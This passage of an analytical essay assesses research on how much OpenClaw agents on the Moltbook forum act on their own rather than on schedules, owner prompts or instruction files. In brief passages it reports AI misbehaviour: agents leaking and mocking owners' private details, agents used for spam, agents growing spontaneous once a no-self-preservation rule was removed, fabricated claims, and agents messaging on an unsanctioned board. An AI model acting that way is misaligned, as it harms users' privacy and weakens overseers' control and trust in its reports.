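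Testing Li's method directly requires agents with a known schedule. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* used such agents, and its researchers started a session for each one every 20 minutes for a week. That would be 504 sessions per agent, but the study reports about 400, and the researchers restarted some by hand after server trouble. If the missing fifth was scattered at random, the gaps between sessions would have a CoV of about 0.45. Agents that also skipped a few posts would exceed Li's limit of 0.5, even though the experiment was designed to keep them on schedule.

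### Who chose the words

Timing can at best show what started a turn, not who chose the topic or the wording. Tarn's invented post about the double invoice went out on a heartbeat at 10:30 and would count as part of a regular posting pattern, but Ines had requested the topic two hours earlier. If she had typed "have a look at Moltbook" at three in the afternoon, Tarn's next comment would have broken the pattern, even though Tarn might have chosen both the thread and the argument.

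Li's "autonomous" accounts are therefore better described as scheduled ones, and a schedule is a standing instruction. Whoever wrote the owner's files may also have decided what the accounts post. *When Agents Talk* points out that an operator can set up those files to promote spam or manipulation, so harmful posts needn't come from any intention of the agent's. An account set up this way could post every four hours for a month without further input from its operator and, judged by timing, would rank among the most autonomous on the forum.

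## Post content: comparison with instructions and with owners

Several research teams compared the wording of posts, rather than their timing, with the forum's instructions, what owners write on X, and agents' descriptions of themselves. They could not remove a text from other people's assistants and see what changed, so they looked for resemblance. This is weaker evidence because two texts can be alike without either having influenced the other.

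### Topics that skill.md suggests

Moltbook's skill.md explains how to post and suggests things to post about. Li checked 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks against three of the suggested themes and found 5,585 matches, or 2.46%.

- Life as an AI: 3,110 posts (1.37%)
- Advice on a tricky problem: 1,720 posts (0.76%)
- Helping "my human": 755 posts (0.33%)

At face value, the file explains the topic of about one post in forty. This is almost certainly too low, because the matching must have been narrow. Li also reports that the phrase "my human" appeared in 17.2% of posts before the February outage and 4.4% after it, so the phrase was at least thirteen times as common as the matched theme. Even after the outage, 4.0% of posts were about consciousness, compared with 1.37% for life as an AI, though the two subjects are hard to tell apart.

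Li's count also covers only a post's topic. If an assistant visits because of the forum's entry in its checklist and then posts about cryptocurrency, the count puts that post outside the file's influence, even though the assistant would not have posted without the forum's text.

Matching can also attribute too much to the file. Tarn's invented post begins "A supplier billed my human twice", and a loose pattern would trace it to skill.md, although Ines supplied the topic. A language model on a forum for AIs might also write about life as an AI without any suggestion to do so.

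Li's 2.46% depends heavily on which other posts are in the data. Feng and colleagues count 356,389 token-trading posts on 9 February alone, more than Li's whole collection. Adding them would lower the figure to about 1%, even if assistants used skill.md in the same way.

Li classes "my human" as suggested by the platform, because skill.md contains the phrase and prompts such as "share something you helped your human with today". The phrase probably did come from the platform, though agents could also have picked it up from each other's posts. Li's account of its decline is less convincing. Li attributes the decline of other themes after the outage to human prompting, but says "my human" declined because the outage disrupted the platform's suggestions, and offers no evidence of this. A surge of other posts could explain this decline and the others.

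Posts on the suggested themes averaged 38.16 upvotes and 23.45 comments, against 7.74 and 16.86 for other posts. But 52.5% of the other posts contained promotional material, compared with 16.6% of those on the suggested themes, so the comparison is partly between ordinary posts and advertisements. A few very popular posts can also raise an average substantially. The figures therefore don't show that an assistant would gain votes by following the file.

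### Steps in the routine and advice outside it

Zerhoudi and colleagues tested how the instructions affect what agents do, as well as what they write about. They compared 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments with archived versions of the forum's files. For each of six changes to the files, they compared the seven days before with the seven days after, or with the four days after for the March redesign. They also distinguished actions that heartbeat.md lists as steps, such as commenting, from actions that skill.md only recommends, such as upvoting. They conclude that agents do whatever is in the heartbeat loop but not what is in a reference document.

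The claim fits how OpenClaw works, since heartbeat.md enters the context at every visit and skill.md usually doesn't. It also fits some of the totals. Agents commented constantly, but 97.3% of comments received no upvote, and 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts, which the routine did not ask them to do before March. The redesign around 1 March added replies and upvotes to the routine, so it offers the most direct test of the claim.

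| Action | Before March | From March | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying under one's own post | Not in the routine | First priority | 13.1% of threads | 12.7% |
| Upvoting comments | Advice in skill.md | In the routine | 4.4% of comments | 4.8% |
| Upvoting posts | Advice in skill.md | In the routine | 62.5% of posts | 60.9% |
| Posting | In the routine | In the routine, with a warning against needless posts | 33,868 a day | 17,616 a day |

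If agents carry out whatever the routine contains, the figures in the first three rows should have risen sharply, but they hardly changed. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that replying behavior needed more than four days to change. However, assistants fetch heartbeat.md at each visit, so most would have had the new text within hours. Scripts that never read the file may have diluted the effect.

Only posting changed much. The fall was supposedly caused by the warning against needless posts, which is advice that leaves the decision to the model. Zerhoudi and colleagues still count it among the hard constraints. The fall may also just be the end of a surge. Daily posts had jumped from 12,176 to 31,629 after 25 February, when the operators added a puzzle that made posting harder, and in March they were still well above the level before the jump.

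The ban on cryptocurrency promotion in the board "general" has a similar problem. After the operators added it to skill.md on 14 February, these posts fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day, but their share of the board fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. If the counts and shares cover the same days, the board's other posts fell 79%, from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, although no instruction called for that.

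New accounts' first-day activity fell by 88% after the cap of 8 February, and nearly all of the drop was in comments. Here too the whole forum was changing, with total comments falling from a peak of 2.2 million in one day in early February to fewer than 10,000 a day on 11 and 12 February.

Agents followed some of the advice. Posts collected about 3.2 million upvotes over the whole period, though upvoting became part of the routine only at the end. The instructions surely matter, but these before-and-after comparisons cannot separate their effect from that of everything else that happened on the forum in the same weeks.

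### Agents and their owners on X

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* uses 86,497 posts by 20,894 agents, collected on 2 February 2026. Five days later, the researchers collected up to ten recent X posts from each owner they could identify, leaving out replies, reposts and the standard message owners post to claim an agent. This gave them 10,659 agent-owner pairs with text from both.

They measured 43 features of each owner's and each agent's writing, such as how often it mentions cryptocurrency, how negative it is and how many capital letters it uses. For each feature, they calculated Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, between owners and their agents. It is 1 if the owners rank in the same order as their agents, and 0 if higher-ranked owners tend to have neither higher-ranked nor lower-ranked agents.

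| Group of features | Statistically significant | Median ρ | Strongest significant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics | 5 of 6 | 0.101 | Cryptocurrency (0.166) |
| Values | 6 of 7 | 0.043 | Political leaning, as a language model rated it (0.061) |
| Emotion | 10 of 12 | 0.064 | Share of negative words (0.153) |
| Style | 16 of 18 | 0.077 | Share of capital letters (0.174) |
| All | 37 of 43 | 0.067 | Share of capital letters (0.174) |

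These correlations are small. In a random pair of owners, the one who writes more about cryptocurrency would also have the agent that writes more about it roughly 56% of the time, ignoring ties. For a feature with the median correlation, the figure would be about 52%. The true resemblance is probably somewhat larger, because ten X posts are only a rough measure of a person and half the agents had written two posts or fewer. The researchers compare their figures with a correlation of 0.10 to 0.15 for one person's style on two platforms, but the study they cite is about how characters in film scripts adapt to each other's speech, so the benchmark is doubtful.

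The link to the particular owner seems real. When the researchers shuffled the pairs 10,000 times, the same 37 features differed from the random pairings. Overall similarity, measured separately, was 0.288 for true pairs and 0.205 for random ones.

### How the resemblance might arise

An agent can resemble its owner because she wrote the resemblance into a file, or because it built up from chats and shared documents. To separate these two explanations, the researchers looked at the roughly 5,300 agents with no public bio on Moltbook. Of the 37 features that were significant in the full sample, 33 remained so in this group, and the median correlation was slightly higher, at 0.074. They take this as evidence that explicit configuration is not the main cause of the resemblance.

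This rules out much less than it seems to. The agent writes its own bio when it registers, as the researchers acknowledge, and an empty bio doesn't show that the owner left SOUL.md unchanged. Ines could have written a detailed persona file for Tarn and never thought about its Moltbook profile.

Their other argument is that pairs that match in one group of features tend to match in the others, with an average correlation of 0.092. Separate settings for topic and tone would not produce this pattern, but a single persona file could, and the researchers concede that they cannot rule this out. Marek's invented file for Pip, for example, sets both a warm tone and an interest in big questions in three sentences.

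A shared language could also produce much of the pattern. An owner who writes on X in Chinese probably has an agent that posts in Chinese. The researchers removed characters outside the basic Latin set before measuring most features and used English keyword lists, so the owner's and agent's texts would both have unusual scores for topics, pronouns and word length. None of the main tests separates pairs by language. Sharing a language is still a form of owner influence, but a much simpler one than passing on values.

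Another possible explanation is that some owners wrote their agents' posts themselves. The researchers removed 2,142 accounts with a CoV above 1.0, and 32 of the 37 features survived, but this filter does not work for accounts with only two posts. A second possibility is that the agents influenced what their owners posted on X. The researchers argue that they could not have, because the X posts came before the agents existed. However, they collected each owner's latest posts without a date limit, and some owners probably wrote about their agents that week. This might have raised the correlation for AI as a topic (0.101), but it would hardly affect the use of pronouns.

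Private details are more direct evidence that an owner's information reaches the forum. The researchers used a language model to find personal facts about owners that were missing from the agent's bio. It flagged posts by 34.6% of agents with high confidence, and about three-quarters of the flagged posts included details about the owner's work. Two of the researchers checked 376 of these posts and rejected 12%. An agent can invent a fact about its owner, so a flagged post may not be a true disclosure, but a correct detail must have come from the owner's messages, files or accounts.

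Agents that resembled their owners more were slightly more likely to reveal something, by 1.3 percentage points per standard deviation of resemblance. Nearly half of the flagged posts had a negative or mocking tone, which the researchers find hard to reconcile with owners who wanted to share the information. If they are right, much of this content came from neither a standing instruction nor a nudge, as when Tarn turned Ines's complaint about late deliveries into a post she never asked for.

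### The 1.9% overlap

Zerhoudi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared owners' profiles on X with agents' bios on Moltbook, found a "topic overlap" of 1.9%, and concluded that the owner's identity has no measurable effect on the agent's behaviour. The figure is a Jaccard score, which divides the number of different words two texts share by the number of different words in both together:

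J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|

Suppose Ines's profile on X reads "Bicycle mechanic. Coffee, canals, old steel frames" and Tarn's bio reads "I help run a bicycle workshop and chase late invoices". A reader could easily guess that the two belong together, but they share only one of their 16 distinct words, or 6%, and "mechanic" and "workshop" count as unrelated.

Nearly all short texts score low on this measure. Zerhoudi and colleagues report the overlap between a post and a direct comment on it as 3.2% in one place and 0.69% in another. On X, 71.1% of the owners had no description. If the average counts those owners as zeros, the rest average about 6.6%, close to the invented example. The 1.9% is therefore very weak evidence about whether owners influence their agents.

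Both results can be true. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured how many words two profiles share, while *Behavioral Transfer* measured whether owners who rank high on a feature have agents that also rank high. Agents were on average much more cheerful than their owners (sentiment of 0.447 against 0.129 on a scale from −1 to 1), but gloomier owners still had slightly gloomier agents. The samples also differ, since *Behavioral Transfer* leaves out owners who had posted nothing on X except the claim message.

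The conclusions conflict, and both are overstated. Owners do have a consistent influence on what their agents post, but a median correlation of 0.067 is too weak to call the agents "behavioral extensions" of their owners. On this evidence, most agents sound more like one another than like their owners.

### Agents and their own descriptions

An agent's profile description might be a better guide to its posts than its owner's account on X. Feng and colleagues studied the 32,915 agents in their MoltNet dataset with descriptions of at least 50 characters, using a small language model to score how close in meaning each description was to each of the agent's posts and comments. To see what chance would produce, they also scored posts and comments against other agents' descriptions, and set a threshold that only 5% of these random pairings passed.

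Among the real pairings, 5.83% of posts and 11.03% of comments passed. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents' declared interests do not drive the vast majority of their activity. The result for posts is hardly better than chance. But a strict threshold also excludes moderate matches, so a post that fails it may still relate to the description. Swapping descriptions also changes little if they are very similar. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 62% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology, and many of the rest as helpers.

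Among agents that stayed active for a week, the average similarity between posts and descriptions fell slightly, from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 over the first seven days. Feng and colleagues suspect outside influences such as other agents. A simpler explanation may be that new agents often introduce themselves first, as an early guide for owners recommended, and introductions resemble descriptions. The many token-trading posts could add to the drift, since Feng and colleagues don't mention excluding them from this comparison.

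They also report that agents "respond strongly" to upvotes. For each agent, they found its most upvoted post and calculated the share of its posts that came after it. This share was about 60% for the agents with the most karma and fell to about 35% for those with a karma of 5.

Some of this would happen without any response to votes. If an agent has n posts and its most popular one is equally likely to be any of them, the average share that comes afterwards is

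(n − 1) ÷ 2n

Chance alone would give 33% for agents with three posts, 37.5% for four and nearly 50% for a hundred, so the 35% at the lower end is about what we would expect from agents with three or four posts. Only the extra ten points or so among popular agents need explaining. Votes may have been easier to get in the forum's first days, which would put the most popular post early in an agent's history. An owner who sees a popular post may also encourage their assistant to write more, in which case the upvotes would have influenced the assistant through its owner.

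Feng and colleagues also found that 71% of 9,214 agents moved further from their descriptions after their most popular post. If agents drift from their descriptions anyway, splitting their posts at any point would tend to show the same thing.

### Shared models and shared files

The cause of the similarity among agents is uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the uniform bios, agreeable tone and similar vocabulary to the language models, because none of the six changes to the forum's files altered these traits. Many agents may run on closely related models. Only 1.5% name their model in their bios, but 89% of those name Claude.

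However, unchanged instructions could have the same effect. Many owners probably kept OpenClaw's default SOUL.md, and the forum's sample commands always sent posts to "general". Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted on a board that matched their bio. They present this as a gap between identity and behaviour, but copying the sample command would produce it too. A shared model and a shared file would affect posts in much the same way, so comparing finished posts cannot show which was responsible.

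A post that matches neither the forum's suggestions nor its owner is not necessarily the agent's own idea, because the owner may have asked for it or another agent's post may have prompted it. The best candidates for initiative in these datasets are complaints about the token trading. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it on boards that had nothing to do with cryptocurrency, and 305 of them were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The agents were reacting to what they saw on the forum, and few owners would have thought to ask for such a post. But skill.md encouraged agents to correct bad posts, and an owner annoyed by the spam could have dictated a complaint.

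## Test deployments: what assistants do under known instructions

Researchers who deploy their own assistants have the text that each assistant received, which Moltbook's records don't include. They know what the persona file contained, what started each turn and what anyone typed beforehand, so they can change one text and see which posts change. They can't control the feed, which differs at every visit and comes mostly from strangers' accounts.

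### Thirteen agents on Moltbook for a week

For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, a team at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week in spring 2026. The control agent used OpenClaw's default files and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four agents had a different SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md, the file of operating instructions.

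The extra rules varied autonomy and memory. Under the full-autonomy rules, an agent could post freely, pick its own topics and start conversations without waiting for a person. Under the limited rules, it had to check that each post was necessary, accurate and safe, and stay out when uncertain. At each level of autonomy, one agent kept its memory files and the other started every session without them.

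All thirteen agents had the same checklist, which began with an order to complete every step at every session. The steps were to answer replies, find three interesting posts among the newest 25, comment, upvote, follow other agents, write a post "if inspired" and save the time of the visit. Every agent, including those with full autonomy, therefore had standing instructions to visit and comment. The model could still choose which posts to answer, what to write, and whether to start a thread.

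The results below combine posts and comments. Questions and disagreement are reported per 100 sentences, and phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but" count as disagreement.

| Agent | Difference from the control | Average words | Questions | Disagreement | Boards used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 91.9 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona: cryptic, speaks rarely | 9.3 | 0 | 3.2 | 5 |
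| Explainer | Persona: warm, thorough | 261.5 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona: argues the other side | 122.1 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona: adapts to others' tone | 84.3 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Model | 215.9 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 190.9 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 95.6 | 0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144.5 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | Full autonomy, memory | 89.0 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
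| Drifter | Full autonomy, no memory | 66.2 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Limited autonomy, memory | 84.5 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Limited autonomy, no memory | 93.2 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

The persona files had the largest effects, mostly in the intended direction. Oracle's file tells it to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph, and Oracle averaged nine words. Explainer's calls for analogies, examples and structured answers, and Explainer wrote 28 times as much. The style instructions still held after several hundred sessions on a busy forum, which is useful to know, but it is unsurprising that an agent instructed to disagree did so.

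The paper reports no significance tests, but the control and the four agents with extra rules had the same model and SOUL.md, so the differences among them give a rough idea of how much agents vary by chance. Their averages ran from 66 to 93 words, from 4.8 to 10.8 for disagreement and from 4 to 11 boards. These ranges probably overstate chance variation, since the rules may have had effects too. Even so, Oracle and Explainer are far outside the range for length, though Mirror is within it, and Contrarian is far outside the range for disagreement. All four personas are within the range for boards, so there is no good evidence that a persona affects where an agent posts.

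Changing the model while keeping the default persona also changed how the assistants posted. The two Claude models wrote more than twice as much as the control, and all four models disagreed more often. GPT 5.4 asked no questions, although nothing in its files forbade them. Oracle asked none either, but its file includes the rule "Never ask questions." Someone who saw only the two accounts could not tell that the model explained the lack of questions in one case and the persona file probably explained it in the other.

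### What the full-autonomy rules changed

Full autonomy made little difference to anything the researchers measured. The two agents with full autonomy averaged 78 words and the two with limited autonomy averaged 89, even though the limited agents' rules asked for short responses. Disagreement was 6.0 for the fully autonomous agents and 5.9 for the others. Maverick asked far more questions than the rest of its group. The paper attributes this to autonomy combined with memory, but the evidence is a single agent.

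Ghost used the most boards, despite a rule against joining new ones without careful thought. The researchers suggest that an agent without memory forms no habits and so wanders more, but Drifter had no memory either and used only five boards. Both agents may also have remembered some earlier visits. The researchers wiped their memory files, but OpenClaw kept each agent in one continuous session across cron jobs, so earlier visits may have stayed in the context until the gateway compressed them.

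A further problem is that the cron message that woke the agents differed between groups. The control and persona agents were instructed to engage "per your SOUL.md personality", the model agents "with the platform", and the rules agents "per your AGENTS.md operational rules". The model and rules agents therefore differed from the control in their wake-up message as well as in the variable being tested. Under the default SOUL.md, an assistant should have opinions and may disagree. All four rules agents disagreed less than the control, including Maverick and Drifter, which had rules to express opinions and take positions. The most likely reason is that their wake-up message pointed them to a different file. If so, the wording of that message changed the agents' tone more than the grant of full autonomy did.

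The paper's abstract calls personality "the dominant behavioral lever", but a later section concludes that no layer dominates everywhere. The later conclusion is better supported. Persona had the largest effect on length and style, followed by the model and then the operating rules. The paper contradicts itself on boards, calling the spread between models the starkest difference in one place and surprisingly small in another. It also attributes the control's use of eight boards to the default files rather than the model. But the four model agents had the same default files and used fewer boards, so the difference must come from the model, the wake-up message or chance.

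The paper doesn't report the number of posts, which would be the best measure of initiative. The researchers collected each account's totals but published only averages and ratios. Some agents had conflicting instructions. The shared checklist required comments at every session, while Oracle's persona allowed one contribution per long session and Ghost's rules were to stay out when in doubt. The totals would have shown whether these agents followed the forum routine or their owner's file.

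### One agent per setting

Each setting had a single agent. Roughly 400 sessions give a fair estimate of that agent's average, but they don't show how much a second agent with the same files would have differed. The sessions also aren't independent, because each continued the previous one's conversation.

Some output is also missing, because Moltbook hides a post until the agent solves the puzzle and suspends an account after ten failures. A model worse at the puzzles would have fewer visible posts, and those might not be typical of what it wrote.

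The agents shared a server and a forum, so they could also affect one another. The paper reproduces an exchange about memory in which the GPT agent proposed that continuity lies in how a memory is retrieved, and the Sonnet agent replied that this was "a better account" than its own. So part of what the Sonnet agent wrote came from the model that the researchers were comparing it with.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, measured how much contact between agents changes them. They made groups of eight identical copies of a Qwen model, gave each copy a private brief on a budget question and had the copies talk in pairs for 30 rounds. Before and after, every copy filled in a short personality questionnaire unrelated to budgets. Copies that had talked changed their answers more than copies that had only read the brief,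 by 0.92 points in one scenario and 0.91 in the other, summed over five traits. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a group of agents in contact counts as one observation, however many agents it has.

In the control for solitary writing, copies that produced the same amount of text alone also moved, by 0.69 and 0.71 points more than those that had only read the brief. That leaves about 0.2 points for the conversation partner, which could be chance with so few groups. Most of the shift may come from a model reading its own accumulated text, which happens to any assistant that keeps its session. On Moltbook, the thirteen agents probably wrote only a small part of what each of them read. The more serious limit is that they all ran in the same week, so another week's feed might have given different results.

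### Six agents that waited for instructions

*Agents of Chaos* covers initiative in more detail but has no measurements of this kind. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty researchers worked with six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had email accounts and a shared Discord server, and they could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

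The agents had enough freedom to take on projects. To get an email account, for example, an agent could have listed the steps in HEARTBEAT.md or a cron job and done a little at each wake-up. The researchers were surprised that the agents did this very rarely or never. Instead, the agents asked their owners for detailed instructions, even Ash, which had been told to act autonomously. People started most of the actions in the study. The paper concludes that getting an agent to behave autonomously was closer to traditional programming than one might expect, with plain sentences in place of code.

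The scheduler often failed to fire heartbeats and cron jobs, and some agents, including Ash, had no working cron jobs for the first few days. A person often had to notice the failure and restart the job, or send the agent a message such as "check email". An upgrade on 10 February fixed some of these problems. The researchers say the faults may explain some of the agents' passivity, but they report that even after the upgrade the agents did not plan their own work without explicit instructions.

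This later observation covers only part of two weeks, and the paper gives no count of heartbeats or of unprompted actions. Still, a broken scheduler is a poor explanation for the lack of unfinished plans in HEARTBEAT.md, since an agent can write a plan there without a working timer. Constant messages from twenty researchers may be a better one, since an agent with a queue of requests has little reason to invent more. The heartbeat prompt also directed the agents to their checklist, so a model that did what the checklist said and then stopped was following its instructions correctly.

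One exception was an agent that set up an email service over several hours, comparing providers and correcting its own mistakes, though according to the paper the agents needed a lot of human help with email. Another was Flux, which created a cron job to keep checking for another agent's messages, but only after a researcher had asked the two to keep answering each other.

Bau Lab, the research group that hosts the agents, makes them sound more independent on its website than they do in the paper. Mira, one of the Claude agents, has an introduction there that mentions "cold-emailing everyone in the lab before anyone told me to stop". According to the paper, the researchers had told the agents to send greeting emails to lab members and had supplied the names, though Mira may have overdone it. The website also says the agents repaired a broken email connection at three in the morning "without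 being asked". If a heartbeat included a check of the inbox, fixing the connection was a sensible step towards a task the agent already had, but choosing to fix it rather than report it still showed a little initiative.

The paper is inconsistent about whether Ash made one Moltbook post on its own initiative. The researchers had installed the agents' access to the forum by hand. Ash's owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it, and Ash published a long account of a dispute over an email, after writing and deleting several versions. A later passage says Ash posted this "autonomously". By the test of removing a text, the post was an owner nudge, because Ash probably wouldn't have posted without the request, though the angle and wording were largely Ash's. If researchers with complete logs can confuse prompted and autonomous posts, owners recalling an old post will probably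 do so more often.

### Removing the instruction to have no goals

*OpenLife* ran six agents built on OpenClaw for about twelve weeks from late March 2026, using newer models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4. Each agent's purpose was to keep itself running on a limited budget, not to serve an owner. The researchers fixed faults and made changes the agents requested, but did not direct their daily activity.

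To measure initiative, the researchers sorted about 10,500 Discord messages. They counted a message as a reaction if somebody had written in the previous 15 minutes and as spontaneous otherwise. For the first month the agents mostly reacted. In late April the researchers removed a default system prompt passage that began "You have no independent goals" and ruled out pursuing self-preservation or power. Spontaneous messages then rose steeply.

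Deleting the ban may not explain the agents' new behaviour, because the researchers made other changes at about the same time. They replaced the description of the agent as a personal assistant with one of "artificial life, living in the real world", and relabelled the speakers in its transcripts from Assistant and User to Self and Other. If deleting the ban was enough on its own, that would suggest the models have a tendency that OpenClaw's default text suppresses. If the new description was responsible, the agents were playing a role written for them. *OpenLife* had no comparison group that received only one of the changes, and the researchers say they can't cleanly separate emergence from the reframing.

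The measure is also generous, because it counts a message written during a heartbeat as spontaneous if the chat has been quiet for 15 minutes, even though a timer started the turn. When the researchers limited each agent to $15 a day in May, the total number of messages fell but the spontaneous share stayed high. They add that a model that is competent at solving problems it is given is much weaker at finding its own.

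The default passage is the most relevant part for ordinary owners. If an assistant still has that passage in its system prompt and never starts anything on Moltbook without being asked, it is partly following instructions from OpenClaw's programmers.

### Assistants with no forum task

A direct test would be to give an OpenClaw assistant a Moltbook account, leave the forum out of HEARTBEAT.md or delete the file, and count the visits. Nobody seems to have published one. It would be easy to run, since a week of default heartbeats gives 336 chances to visit. If the assistant never visited, its true rate would probably be below 1% per heartbeat (the usual upper limit for an event that never occurs in 336 independent trials is 3 ÷ 336).

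Removing the forum's entry would not quite guarantee that an assistant stops checking the forum. The default AGENTS.md, which *Behavioral Determinants* reprints, has a section headed "Be Proactive!" that discourages answering every heartbeat with HEARTBEAT_OK. It suggests checking things such as email, the calendar, the weather and mentions on social media. An assistant with a Moltbook account might look for mentions there because of that last suggestion. The same file discourages posting, though, by listing public posts among the actions to ask about first.

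The closest experiment, which did not involve a forum, is *Read and Ignore* (Kozachek and Srivastava, 2026). The researchers put agents in folders of invented public-service records, such as a hospital's staffing plans, where nothing changed unless the agent changed it, because in a live setting nobody can distinguish a model that sets its own direction from one that responds to events. Ten models received prompts such as "Do what you want." and had up to 50 turns. They read the records in 96.9% of the runs but wrote something or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. That share was 86.0% when the prompt explicitly asked for a summary. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction. This fits what happened in the laboratory in February, although this experiment had no faulty scheduler.

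A vaguer instruction hardly helped. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, which is close to what many owners put in a checklist, nine of the ten models produced something in 19% of the runs and worked on one of the problems hidden in the records in 3.1%. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, worked on one in 87% of its runs, though in 35% it also wrote claims that contradicted the records.

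A high rate of activity can mean very little. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90% of its open-ended runs, but most of the files it wrote were "hello world" filler. Most of the ten models were small or already old by late 2026, and the result for Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the low average would not hold for better ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents under test had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board in July. That is a strong reason not to apply findings from early 2026 to stronger models.

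Agents in other experiments have no task but get a good deal of encouragement to act. The system prompt in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes the agent as task-free, but it also includes the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore", and the software runs the model again as soon as it finishes. The agent's activity is as much a response to an instruction as Maverick's was. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes a program that starts work when its user has been away for half an hour. It received no task, but it chose from routines that its developers had built in, and their policy barred it from publishing anything.

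*The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) proposes a much stricter standard, the Idle-Gap Test, which counts activity as self-directed only if it happens with no prompt, scheduled trigger or outside event. Activity during a heartbeat can never pass, because the timer is a scheduled trigger. The test would therefore treat an assistant that thinks of a new subject for a post at the 10:30 heartbeat the same as one that posts whatever is on its checklist. This is a reasonable way to classify software, but it doesn't help explain a particular post because it ignores the choices a model makes after a trigger.

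## Interviews and individual cases: what owners say they did

Usually only the owner of an ordinary assistant on Moltbook knows what he typed before a post appeared, so the most direct way to learn who decided on the post is to ask him.

### The founder and the reporters

People who watched the forum in its first weeks disagreed about how much owners directed the posts. Matt Schlicht, its founder, said that the agents check in and act by themselves, but CNBC reported that posting appeared to follow explicit human direction.

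OpenClaw's timer and the forum's instruction files support Schlicht's account, but some owners' recollections support CNBC's. In Hotel Existence's *openclaw adventures*, an owner recalls that his bot made a first post after he connected it. He then asked it for a post about replicants and social networks. The bot replied that Moltbook had to be configured first, and it took three or four more exchanges, including a link to its own earlier post, before it found its settings and posted again. The second post followed an owner nudge, and the bot's confusion suggests that no scheduled visits were running. Lewis quotes a post from the forum's second day in which an agent called S1nth said its owner had told it to go and post while he kept scrolling. If that is accurate, the owner's nudge led to the post but left its subject and wording to the model.

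Such examples don't refute Schlicht, because the same assistant can post both on request and on a timer. The two sides disagree about how often each happens, and a few anecdotes can't settle that.

### How the researchers found eleven owners

For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, researchers from the University of Chicago and Stanford interviewed eleven owners in July and August 2026. They had collected 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents, and selected 2,525 of those agents that had been active for at least four weeks at a fairly steady rate and whose owners they could identify on X. From this group they picked 50 agents whose writing was unusually varied and distinctive and 50 whose writing was more typical, and offered the owners $30 for an interview.

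All eleven owners were men, and eight had a background in technology. They lived in North America, Europe, Asia and Australia. Six gave video interviews, four answered by email and one did both. The researchers also surveyed 53 owners, out of 285 they had invited, whose agents were more distinctive than the median.

The paper used a loose test to classify the steady accounts as run on a schedule. An account passed if half of its gaps between posts or comments were within a factor of about 2.7 of its median gap, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. An account active at completely random times would normally pass too, scoring about 0.77, below the limit of 1.0. The sample may therefore include owners who prompted their agents by hand.

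### What the owners set up

Each of the eleven owners had configured his agent himself, and all described some curiosity about what would happen. The paper takes its title from Owner E's hope that something "weird" would happen. The table covers six of the owners. Some details come from the agents' own answers.

| Owner | What he gave the agent | What he changed or left alone |
|---|---|---|
| A | A focus on food affordability, from his volunteer work | Widened it to finance when the replies became repetitive |
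| C | Theology, sects, slug biology and an invented religion | Would change the starting material rather than single posts |
| E | Long conversations and books, with no narrow task | According to the agent, supplies no topics and reviews no posts, except on sensitive matters |
| H | A persona file and a three-hour posting schedule | Noticed a period of identical replies |
| J | A strategy for promoting his project | Cared little what the agent wrote if it earned karma and wasn't flagged as spam |
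| K | A fixed order for each post, a list of prohibitions and material from his investment system | Corrected the order and put the limits into code |

Most of this guidance consists of standing instructions, and K's are the strictest. According to his agent, each post must open with a current event, continue with a historical precedent and a named philosophical frame, and end with a question. K's program discards any draft that breaks a rule, and the agent claimed that most of its drafts are never posted. The agent still picks the precedent, and it can skip a reply rather than force a comparison.

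J's agent says it posts about the gap between reasoning and physical action to make other agents want to hire humans. It does so under a standing instruction, and may mention J's project only when another agent asks how to close the gap. A reader who saw only the posts could mistake this advertising for an AI musing about its own condition. In his interview, J also described his use of Moltbook in terms of promotion and reach.

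The paper doesn't count how often owners prompted particular posts. The interviewers asked each owner to walk them through his agent's last few posts and what he was doing at the time, which comes close to asking this, but the paper doesn't tabulate the answers. It also doesn't report the answers to a survey question on whether the agent started topics without instruction.

In the survey, 50 of the 53 owners had changed their agent's setup, and about two-thirds made changes at least weekly to affect its behaviour. An owner who adjusts the setup files every week strongly influences the posts without dictating any of them. Under the test of removing a text, each adjustment counts as a standing instruction, though it may last only a few days.

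About 45% of the surveyed owners had given their agent a persona and 53% had supplied material of their own, while 28% had done neither. These are the closest published figures to a count of how many people customise their assistants. They probably overstate how common customising is across the whole forum, because the survey left out owners of less distinctive agents and 81% of the invited owners gave no usable response.

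### What the agents answered, and what owners can miss

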